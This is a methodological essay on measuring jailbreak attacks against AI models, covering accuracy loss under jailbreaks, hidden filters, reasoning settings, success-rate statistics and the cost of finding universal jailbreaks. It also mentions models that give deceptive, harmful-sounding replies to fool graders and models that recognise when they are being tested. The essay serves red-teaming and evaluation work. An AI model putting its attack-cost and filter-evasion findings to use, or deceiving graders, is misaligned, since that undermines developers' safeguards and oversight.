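Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how useful jailbroken replies are without having to judge dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, then used eight jailbreaks to get around the refusals. The jailbreak tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. For example, if a model gets 90% of questions right normally and 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. They count only questions that the jailbroken model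 answers, so a failed jailbreak doesn't count as a wrong answer.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Showing the model many examples of compliance barely reduced its accuracy, but some attacks that used another model to rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Larger models also lost accuracy. Given this evidence, a tester might reasonably have discounted jailbreaks that relied on heavy rewriting or disguise.

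A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. Much of the difference came from encoded requests, because more capable models could decode text that Haiku could not.

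The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues saw the largest losses with attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt, while Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that needed no other model. The choice of attacks may therefore explain part of why Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses. It can't explain all of the difference, because the stronger Claude models lost much less than the weaker ones under the same 28 jailbreaks. Running the rewriting attacks on current models would help separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of model strength.

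Jailbreaks still reduce models' accuracy, although Timm and colleagues write that this "jailbreak tax" "disappears" as models improve. When jailbroken, the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested lost 12% of their accuracy on the questions that needed the least reasoning and 22% on those that needed the most. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. The study covers only one developer's models and uses harmless multiple-choice questions rather than real requests for dangerous help. Many of its jailbreaks would not get past current filters.

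Still, the newer evidence is the better guide to the leading models, and it means that testers can no longer justify ignoring a jailbreak on the grounds that its answers are probably poor. UK AISI got accurate answers with its own jailbreaks, which supports this conclusion. A tester who suspects that an attack makes answers worse can measure the loss by sending harmless questions through the same attack and comparing the scores with those for questions asked without it. The harmless questions should be about as difficult as the harmful ones and need about as much reasoning, or the test will understate the loss.

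### When an expert has to check

Many claims don't require an expert to judge the replies. A careful non-specialist can tell whether a model withheld an answer or gave specific instructions towards the stated goal, and that is enough to compare how well safeguards hold. Asking a chemist to read thousands of replies for this purpose would waste their time.

When a claim is about what an attacker could do with a model's answers, an expert has to check that the answers are accurate. This applies to the safety cases described earlier and to any claim that a jailbreak would help someone make a weapon. A plausible procedure with one wrong step may be useless, and neither a grader following a rubric nor a non-expert reader will reliably notice the error. Some models may also give wrong answers deliberately. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave deceptive replies that sounded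 harmful and fooled automated graders.

Expert review is also necessary when a conclusion depends on a few replies, because average error rates are weak evidence about any one reply. The expert should see the full reply and the original request, but not the grader's verdict. Where access allows, the expert should also see an answer from the same model without safeguards. Otherwise, as Nikolić and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether a poor answer is due to the jailbreak or to the model's own limits. In cybersecurity, a tester can settle some cases by running the code in an isolated system. Most chemical and biological requests can't be tested safely in this way, so the expert's judgement is the best evidence available.

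## Comparing models whose safety training is undisclosed

Accurate grading can show that one model gave harmful help less often than another, but not why. The first model's developer may have trained it on prompts very similar to the test prompts, put a stricter filter in front of it, or prohibited more. Developers publish little about any of this, and they can change a hosted system at any time. An outside tester has to allow for all four of these unknowns when comparing developers.

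| What the tester cannot see | Effect on a comparison | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests and attacks the developer trained on | A model may do well only because the test resembles its training | Use held-out requests and withhold whole attack families |
| Which filters and monitors are running | The tester may credit the model with a filter's work, or the reverse | Save every block notice, and test the same model by several access paths |
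| What the developer's policy is meant to block | An answer that the developer allows may count as a failure | Check each request against published policies, and report disputed requests separately |
| Whether the system changed during the test | Two models, or two halves of one test, may have met different safeguards | Test all models in the same period, and repeat a fixed set of prompts throughout |

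None of these remedies is complete. For example, one developer may have trained its model on a family that the tester withheld, and the tester cannot know this.

### The model and the system around it

Anthropic's API blocked all of FAR.AI's direct requests to Claude Fable 5, so the result is good evidence about the deployed system but no evidence of how the model itself would have answered.

*RefusalBench* faced the same difficulty in May 2026. It tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, without any attack. The prompts came in 47 sets of three, each posing much the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

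The clearest predictor of refusal was whether the model came from Anthropic. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by answers) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval was 15 to 30 when they allowed for similarities between replies to the same prompt, and 6 to 78 when they allowed for similarities between replies from the same model. The wider interval is fairer because the thousands of Anthropic replies came from only four related models, so they are not independent observations of the company.

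Even so, the developer's name is a poor predictor of how often any single model refuses. Kimi K2.6 refused more of the prompts than any Anthropic model did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 66% of the prompts, and its smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 21%.

The researchers attributed the Anthropic result to the access path. Of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 had the same reason code, which was for refusals that cite a safety policy. This suggested to them that the prompts were getting a few standard refusals rather than a fresh judgement each time. On 15 further prompts that any model should refuse, every refusal from an Anthropic model came back as a filter block.

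This interpretation is plausible, but the reason codes only weakly support it, because the scoring rules automatically gave that code to replies that a provider's filter had blocked. A more direct test would send the same prompts to one model by several routes. The researchers used three routes in all (Anthropic's own API, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and the reseller OpenRouter) but report no such comparison.

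A tester can run that comparison whenever a model is available from both its developer and a reseller. If refusal rates differ between the two in the same week and with the same settings, the route is the likely cause. If the rates don't differ, the routes may have the same filters or none. For models with downloadable weights, the tester can also run the model privately and compare the results with those from the developer's service.

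Developers can separate the layers more cleanly by removing some of them. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. That finding concerns the refusals trained into the models. Anthropic had released Opus 4 with classifiers that screened for weapons requests, so the public system was better protected against those requests than the one OpenAI tested.

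*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an earlier FAR.AI analysis of models from the time of OpenAI's o1, argued that developers should always report results both with and without their safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic described its models' capabilities using versions that rarely refused, and Google reported only results with safeguards.

Testers also need to know what a model can do. In the same analysis, o1 scored 70–75% on chemistry questions too harmless to trigger filters, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, both models complied less than 15% of the time. This low rate is better evidence of working safeguards in o1 than in Gemini, which may sometimes have lacked the knowledge to comply.

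### When no block message appears

In 2026 one researcher tested a single undisclosed jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using the 179 requests in FAR.AI's public ClearHarm set. The researcher tested most models with reasoning turned off, or as low as the API allowed, and again with it set to high. The researcher also counted empty replies, which usually mean a filter intervened.

Meta's API blocked 114 of the 179 jailbroken requests to Muse Spark 1.1 with reasoning off and all 179 with it on. Both runs used the same requests, so the extra blocks probably came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, although Meta may instead filter inputs more strictly when reasoning is on. None of the 65 requests that got past the filter with reasoning off produced a fully harmful answer, so something besides the visible blocks was also preventing such answers.

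Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, which had no such filters in this test, gave harmful answers to nearly every request under the same jailbreak. The test cannot show whether filtering explains the difference, because Muse Spark is also a newer model with different safety training.

The absence of block messages does not show that a model has no filter. In the same test, SpaceXAI's API blocked between 30% and 41% of direct requests to Grok but none of the jailbroken ones. A tester who had looked only at the jailbroken requests would have thought that Grok had no filter, when the jailbreak had got past it. Grok 4.5 still gave only one harmful reply, which was incomplete, so the model or some less visible safeguard must have stopped the rest.

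A filter can also return ordinary text. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned few empty replies, but with reasoning on, 115 of its 179 replies to the jailbroken requests were under 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A monitor may have been replacing longer answers with a stock refusal, or Google may have trained the model to refuse briefly. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no empty replies and no harmful ones, which could likewise be the result of a filter or of training. A filter can also pass the request to another model, as with Fable 5.

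The accurate entry in a results table is therefore "no block observed". A tester can learn more by saving the full API response, including error codes, the stated reason for stopping and the name of the model that replied. Many refusals with identical wording suggest a filter or a template. It also helps to send some direct requests alongside the jailbroken ones, since the plainest requests are the most likely to trigger a filter.

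### Settings that change the result

#### Reasoning

The undisclosed jailbreak worked on 99.4% of requests to Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off and 23.5% with it on. For its successor, Kimi K3, the rates were about 20% with reasoning off and zero with it on. K3 is much harder to jailbreak under matched settings, but a tester who ran K2.5 with reasoning and K3 without it would have measured 23.5% and about 20% and reported almost no improvement.

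The effect varies between models and can reverse, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. Reasoning did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro from the jailbreak, and the model appeared to use the extra reasoning to make its harmful answers more detailed.

Settings with the same name can mean different things for different models. Timm and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at "high", which was the highest level for Gemini but the second highest for GPT-5.5. A sensible approach is to report each model's results at its default level and at the level where it did worst. The default results describe what most users encounter, and the worst results matter because an attacker can choose the setting.

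#### Standing instructions

The instructions that accompany every request can affect refusal rates as much as reasoning does. RefusalBench gave all its models the same short instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant, then tried four other versions on 36 of the prompts with five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. The ranking of the providers stayed the same, but a refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the tester publishes the instructions with it.

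#### Output limits

The test conditions differed among the four leading models, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as identical. Besides the differences in reasoning level described earlier, FAR.AI's methodology lists different limits on reply length: 128,000 tokens for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A low limit on reply length can make a model look safer by cutting off a harmful answer before it contains enough detail to count. Timm and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of replies under the lowest limit may have been cut off, and judged that the graders still had enough text to assess. Any remaining bias would have made Gemini look safer, yet it did far worse than the two models with the highest limit, so the limits can't explain that gap.

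Answers can also break down without reaching a limit. In the 23-model test, Gemini 3.1 Pro began about a dozen replies as if complying, then fell into repeating adverbs. The grader gave these replies zero, which is reasonable for measuring whether the attacker got usable help, but counting them as refusals would be a mistake.

#### Test dates

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, 2026, and the other three flagship models in the week of July 13. Two weeks is long enough for a developer to add a filter. The dates matter even more for Fable 5, because FAR.AI tested it after the June suspension and after the new cybersecurity classifier was added, so the results can't show how secure it was at release.

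Test results can quickly become misleading. In the 23-model test, Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak between September and November 2025. In later runs, Grok models resisted the same jailbreak much better. SpaceXAI may have strengthened its safeguards generally or fixed only this jailbreak, and outsiders can't tell which.

Refusals can also change between versions of a model in ways that a single score would not show. In the RefusalBench tests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the prompts about harmless human proteins and Opus 4.7 refused 77%. Both refused every prompt in the highest risk group, so a tester who used only that group would have seen no change.

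#### Account bans

A test that sends thousands of harmful requests from one account looks like abuse, so the developer may suspend the account. If an attack works on 30% of calls, but the developer bans the account after 400 of 1,000 calls and the tester's program records every later error as a refusal, the published success rate would be 12%. The ban is a real safeguard and should be reported separately, but calls that never reached the system should not count as refusals by it.

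Telling the developer about the test beforehand can prevent a ban, but the developer may then exempt the account from checks that ordinary users face, or watch it more closely. The tester should use the same arrangement with every developer, as far as the developers will agree to it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows that models can often recognise tests, but not that they refuse more when they do.

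In refusal tests, recognising a test is easy to confuse with recognising an attack. In at least 86% of Kimi K3's reasoning records from the 23-model test, the model explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. A safeguard should do this, and it would also protect against a real attacker using the same prompt. The result would be misleading only if the model had detected something that a real attack would lack, such as a benchmark's usual formatting or a list of unrelated dangerous requests in alphabetical order.

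Testers can remove such clues by varying the format, mixing in harmless requests and avoiding any mention of an evaluation. If the developer shows the model's reasoning, testers can also compare success rates when the model mentions a test there and when it doesn't. This comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts that look most like tests may differ in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

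### Developers that draw the line in different places

Two models can give different answers because their developers disagree about what is dangerous. The best published example of a developer's intentions is Anthropic's list of cybersecurity uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow. The list is detailed enough for a tester to check individual requests against it.

FAR.AI's technical cyber requests cover six subjects. Three (malware, denial of service and data theft) correspond to uses that Anthropic prohibits outright. The other three (stealing credentials, breaking into networks and gaining higher privileges on a system) fall into its high-risk group. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do such work legitimately, but intends to block these uses until it has better ways of identifying those professionals. If Fable 5 answered a request on any of the six subjects, it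 would therefore generally fail by Anthropic's own standard.

The same may not be true of other developers. A developer that allows penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack the client's own systems, might consider some answers about gaining privileges correct. If the evaluator counts those answers as failures, the score partly measures how far that developer's policy differs from Anthropic's. Counting them as failures could still be right for an evaluator who thinks nobody should get such help anonymously, but the evaluator should then say that the score measures models against the evaluator's own standard.

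Some boundaries also change over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but to let it find those they can. As rival models improve, Anthropic may want to allow a request it previously wanted to block, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change. The list leaves out subjects such as fraud without malware and cryptocurrency theft, some of which separate classifiers cover, so an answer from Fable 5 on one of those subjects isn't a failure of the cybersecurity classifiers.

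Without a published policy, a tester can only guess at the intention behind a pattern of refusals. For prompts about dangerous pathogens in the middle risk group, Anthropic's models refused every task in seven of RefusalBench's eight categories, but only 35% of tasks in the eighth, which asks for data-analysis scripts. Anthropic may have decided that writing scripts is far enough from causing harm, or its filter may have a gap. RefusalBench considers both explanations but could not determine which is correct.

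All four flagship models labelled nearly all of FAR.AI's requests harmful, which makes it less likely that a difference in policy explains the large gaps between them. But these labels don't establish what the developers' policies are, because a company can allow a request that its model calls harmful.

The practical solution is to base the main comparison on requests that every developer says it blocks, and to report the others separately. The shared set may be small, since few policies are as specific as Anthropic's. A tester who includes the other requests in the main comparison should at least show whether the ranking changes without them.

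### Comparing each system with its own baseline

MLCommons accounts for differences between systems by comparing each system's safety under attack with its own safety on direct requests. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) define the Resilience Gap in *AILuminate Security* as the share of safe replies to direct requests minus the share under attack. They sent 1,200 requests to each of 39 text models, applied every attack to every request and used the same automated grader for all replies. On average, 79.9% of replies to direct requests were safe, compared with 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 percentage points.

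Comparing how often a model answers direct requests with how often it answers attacked versions of them controls for some of what an outsider can't see. If a developer deliberately allows a certain kind of request, its model will answer both versions, and the two will largely cancel out. The difference between the rates then reflects the effect of the attacks.

But the gap also hides how safe a system was to begin with. The results by type of harm show the problem.

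| Type of harm | Safe replies, direct | Safe replies, under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 points |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 points |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 points |

The models gave fewer safe replies on sexual content than on any of the other 11 subjects, both before and after the attacks. The gap between those two scores was also smallest on sexual content, but a small gap alone doesn't show resilience, because a system that answers everything would have a gap of zero. Goel and colleagues report both scores as well as the gap, and anyone quoting their results should do the same.

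An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. An attack may make some safe replies unsafe and, by confusing the model, make some unsafe replies safe. Goel and colleagues propose counting the two kinds of change separately, which would distinguish an attack that has no effect from one whose effects cancel out.

The grader is a more serious concern. On a validation set of replies to attacked prompts, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 17.1% of unsafe ones. Its error rates can't have been the same on direct requests, even though both conditions used the same grader. It flagged only about 20% of replies to direct requests, and at the validation error rates it would have flagged at least 29.7% even if every reply had been safe.

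This could account for much of the gap. Applying the correction formula for grader errors to the results under attack lowers the unsafe rate from the observed 40% to about 19%. If the grader had made no mistakes on direct requests, the true rate there would be 20% and the gap would disappear. That assumption is extreme, and the validation set may not match the replies in the full test. Still, testers who use this method should measure the grader's errors separately for direct and attacked requests.

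Goel and colleagues call the benchmark a draft and acknowledge that its grader is not accurate enough for a final version. They tested only open-weight models and did not name them. The public results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, also omits the names, so outsiders can't use the scores to compare developers. MLCommons had planned a full release for early 2026, but in June it still listed the draft.

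### What companies disclose

Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. In the information-sharing category, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−, and Meta received a D+. The other five received a D or D−, including the developer of Grok, which the index calls xAI.

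These grades cover only part of what a tester needs to know. The ten indicators include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions and a description of how the models should behave. This information helps a tester understand the models' settings and policies. The other indicators concern matters such as voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation. None covers which prompts a company used in safety training or which filters run on each access path, so a company could earn top marks without disclosing either.

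The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not. The institute could not independently verify what companies told it, and warns that poor disclosure can be hard to distinguish from poor practice. Testers should therefore not treat a low grade as evidence of weak refusals, or a high grade as a substitute for missing test results.

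### What a fair comparison records

Since so much remains hidden, the tester's own records have to be complete enough for others to judge what differed between the models. For each model, they should include:

- the exact version, the access path and the dates of testing;
- the reasoning level, output limit, standing instructions and any setting that controls randomness;
- every full response, with block notices, errors and the name of the model that replied;
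- results for direct requests and harmless twins, next to the results under attack;
- the developer's published policy on each group of requests, or a note that there is none;
- warnings, bans, exemptions and any contact with the developer about the test;
- results from the fixed set of prompts that the tester repeated to detect changes.

With these records, a tester can claim that one deployed system gave harmful help less often than another under particular attacks and settings during a particular week. But the tester can't conclude that one company's safety training is better than another's, because filters may have caused the difference. Nor can the tester attribute the difference to a filter unless someone has tested the same model without it. If a model resists an attack, outsiders can't tell whether its developer built a general defence or trained it on something very similar.

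Explanations based on a company's values or home country are weaker still. RefusalBench did not find a difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused harmless research requests. But it compared 11 American models with six Asian ones, and refusal rates varied widely within each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It included only one European model, too few to draw any conclusions about Europe.

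## From attempts to success rates, costs and confidence limits

Even with complete records, the same test can yield very different success rates depending on what the tester counts. In a public red-teaming competition in November 2026, Gray Swan recorded 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million messages, a rate of 2.8%, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Quoting either rate without its unit would mislead readers.

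### What a success rate counts

Suppose a tester sends each of 100 harmful requests ten times, using the same attack. Of the 1,000 replies, 60 give harmful help, and those 60 answer 30 different requests.

| Unit | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | How often a single try works | 6% |
| Request | How many requests the model answers at least once in ten tries | 30% |
| Attack | How many attacks work on at least 75% of requests | 0 of 1 |

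Conversations add another unit. If an attacker succeeds on the twentieth message, the success rate is 100% of conversations but only 5% of messages.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published attack success rates are the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. Researchers can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not fix that trial, because the two numbers measure different things.

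Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the higher rate got 392 replies to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The other attack got only one reply. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

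Many tries can make an attack unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies unusually random. The model answered 83% of the requests at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for single direct requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries, though it used a different grader. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same model 50 harmful requests at an ordinary randomness setting. Their grader counted no successes after one try per request, but 50% after 100 tries. A tester who gives an attack 50 tries should therefore give the plain request 50 tries as well.

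The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on another small model, one that rewrites requests and one that uses a fictional scenario. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 replies and the scenario only one, but it trailed by 50 points when each could draw five. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

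Some researchers require an attack to succeed every time instead of at least once. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they removed the grader's randomness, so it reflects inconsistent grading rather than unreliable attacks. Testers have to collect new replies to find out whether an attack is reliable, because regrading the same reply only tests the grader.

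There is no standard way to convert one unit into another. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several messages, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Conley and Chang, who both work at Cisco, report success rates of 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% for the longer attacks.

### Many attempts at the same request

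If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. For attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports a per-attempt success rate of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For 50 attempts, the formula gives a chance of at least one success of about 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. A patient attacker can therefore be more likely than not to succeed even when the per-attempt rate looks negligible.

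The formula usually doesn't describe a real test, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. An average of 1.4% could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance, which gives the 51% above, or that a tenth of the requests have a 14% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, fifty attempts would succeed on only 10% of the requests. If 1.4% of requests always worked and the others never did, extra attempts would not raise the success rate at all. As long as the attempts at each request are independent, differences between requests always make the result lower than the formula predicts. This is why Heverin's results for GPT-4.1 fell well below the prediction.

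The average success rate for a single attempt can also stay about the same while the rate over many attempts changes a great deal. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's replies more random, the success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for 49 attempts rose. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. A small chance adds little to the average, but it is likely to produce a success if the request is repeated enough times.

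A tester who can't make 1,000 attempts per request can estimate the result from fewer. The estimate tends to be too low if the tester measures a separate success rate for each request, applies the formula to each and averages the results. This is because a request with no success in 100 attempts gets an estimated success rate of zero, when its real rate may be one in 500.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters, α and β, to the number of successes on each request. If n attempts have succeeded on a share S of the requests, the estimate for a larger number N is:

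1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. In tests with three attacks, two models and 159 requests, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the actual result at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the obvious method. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly alters letters was less successful than a trained attack at first but more successful by 15 attempts, so ranking the two after one attempt would have given a different order than ranking them after 15.

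These estimates still assume that attempts at the same request are independent, but a real attacker's chance of success can rise or fall from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later tries, while one who keeps sending the same kind of prompt may lose the account or find that the developer has fixed the weakness. The fitted curve also applies only to the requests, attack, model and grader that produced it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the much larger number of queries a model receives in use. It assumes that the later queries resemble the test queries, but attackers have good reason to send different ones.

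### Screening attacks in three stages

FAR.AI had 1,500 attacks, 360 requests and four flagship models, so running every combination once would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Timm and colleagues therefore used a funnel, in which an attack had to pass a small test before they ran a larger one. They judged each combination of attack, model and domain separately.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
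|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage took 240,000 attempts, about a ninth of the full number. The second stage used new requests, so an attack couldn't pass both stages just by working well on the same eight requests. Each stage used equal numbers of technical requests and requests with a stated harmful purpose.

The early thresholds are lower than the final one because eight requests give a very rough estimate. If successes on different requests are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that an attack with a given true success rate passes each stage.

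| True success rate | Passes stage 1 | Passes stage 2 | Passes stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 3% | Almost never |
| 65% | 89% | 96% | 5% |
| 75% | 97% | 99.8% | 56% |
| 85% | 99.7% | Almost always | 99% |

The two screens together discard only about 3% of attacks whose true success rate is 75%, and they pass fewer than 1% of attacks whose true rate is 30%. Requiring six successes out of eight in the first stage would have saved money, but it would have discarded about a third of the attacks with a true rate of 75%.

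The final stage is much less certain for borderline attacks. An attack with a true rate of exactly 75% has only slightly better than even odds of reaching 54 successes, and one with a true rate of 65% occasionally reaches that number by chance. Of 200 attacks with the lower rate, about eight would pass all three stages. Grader error at FAR.AI has the opposite effect, because its graders miss far more successes than they falsely report. A tester who plans to publish an exact count should rerun the attacks that finish near the threshold and report the second result.

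A score of 54 out of 72 establishes that the attack met FAR.AI's rule on FAR.AI's requests. If the tester wants to generalise beyond those requests, even this score leaves wide uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 84%.

### How many trials confirm a jailbreak

An attacker or tester who wants more certainty has to decide how many trials to run. Timm and colleagues calculate this number for their cost estimate with a standard formula:

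n = [(z₁ × √(τ(1 − τ)) + z₂ × √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ]²

Here τ is the threshold for a universal jailbreak, 0.75. The margin δ is 0.10, so the test should reliably recognise an attack with a true rate of 85%. The value z₁ is 1.645, which limits to 5% the chance of accepting an attack whose true rate is only 75%. The value z₂ is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of accepting one at 85%. With these values:

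n = [(1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

Rounding up gives 103 trials. The margin affects the result most, since halving it to five points raises the number to 441.

The 5% limit holds only if the pass mark is high enough. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would average about 77 successes in 103 trials, so the tester has to require about 85 (82%) to reject it 95% of the time. The cost model instead counts 78 successes as a pass, and an attack at exactly 75% would pass almost half the time. The model partly offsets this by lowering the success rates of weaker attacks before it calculates their chance of passing. A tester who uses the same sample size for a real test should use the higher pass mark.

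FAR.AI has only 72 requests per domain, so running 103 trials would require adding requests or repeating some. Repeating requests would give a better estimate of how often the attack succeeds on those 72, but little further evidence about other requests.

### When a test finds nothing

Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol yielded a universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations. Some may still exist, but this result limits how common they are likely to be. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 without a success would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 0.3%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of draws.

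FAR.AI's pool has more than 100 million combinations, so an upper limit of 0.3% is compatible with hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks. The result is still useful for comparing models. Grok 4.5 had 63 successes in the same pool, which implies a rate between about 5% and 8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18, which implies a rate between 1.1% and 2.8%. Both ranges are well above the 0.3% limit for the two resistant models.

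The limit is much weaker for any one kind of attack. With about 43 random combinations for each core strategy, finding no successes rules out only success rates above roughly 7% for that strategy. The 500 expert combinations can't tighten these limits, because the red-teamer chose them deliberately and the formula requires random draws. They are still good evidence that a skilled person using the same techniques would struggle.

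Missed detections raise the limit further, because the calculation assumes that the test detects every universal jailbreak it tries. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%, or 600,000 combinations out of 100 million. Jailbreaks near the threshold are the most likely to be missed. With FAR.AI's average grader errors, an attack that works on 75% of requests would appear to work on about 58%, and would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the threshold of 54 out of 72. The limit therefore applies mainly to jailbreaks that work on nearly every request, or that produce replies explicit enough for the graders to detect.

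### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI also reports its results in dollars, in two ways. The first is a simple average, which divides the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This average is $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. *TRACE* (2026) uses much the same measure for single requests, dividing the average effort per request by the success rate. It then divides the result by the same figure for an undefended model to show how much a defence increases the effort needed.

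To calculate the $58, FAR.AI counted any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes that amount as enough to develop an attack that works "across every domain we tested", but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The average for one domain can be lower than the overall figure, because the overall count includes a jailbreak only once even if it works in several domains.

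An attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to a sequential attacker, who takes candidates from the pool in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 requests. The search ends with the first candidate that passes. The estimate multiplies four factors, shown here with invented numbers.

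| Factor | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | Average cost of the text sent and received, at the developer's API prices | $0.10 |
| Attempts per candidate | 8, plus 95 more for the share that pass the screen | 8 + 10% × 95 = 17.5 |
| Candidates tried | Pool size divided by the number expected to pass both tests | 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 |
| Near-duplicate factor | How much the successful candidates overlap | 2 |
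| Expected cost | Product of the four | $175 |

The model calculates how many candidates should pass by multiplying each one's chance of passing the screen by its chance of passing confirmation, then adding up the results. For confirmation, it treats a candidate with a measured success rate of 50% or less as certain to fail, and one at 90% or more as fully reliable.

The near-duplicate factor raises the cost when the successful attacks are variations on one idea. The overlap between two attacks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number used by either or both, excluding any technique common to the whole pool. Suppose ten jailbreaks are equally likely to pass. If they have nothing in common, they count as ten and the factor is 1. If each pair overlaps by half, they count as 1.8 distinct jailbreaks and the factor is 5.5. If all ten are identical, the factor is 10.

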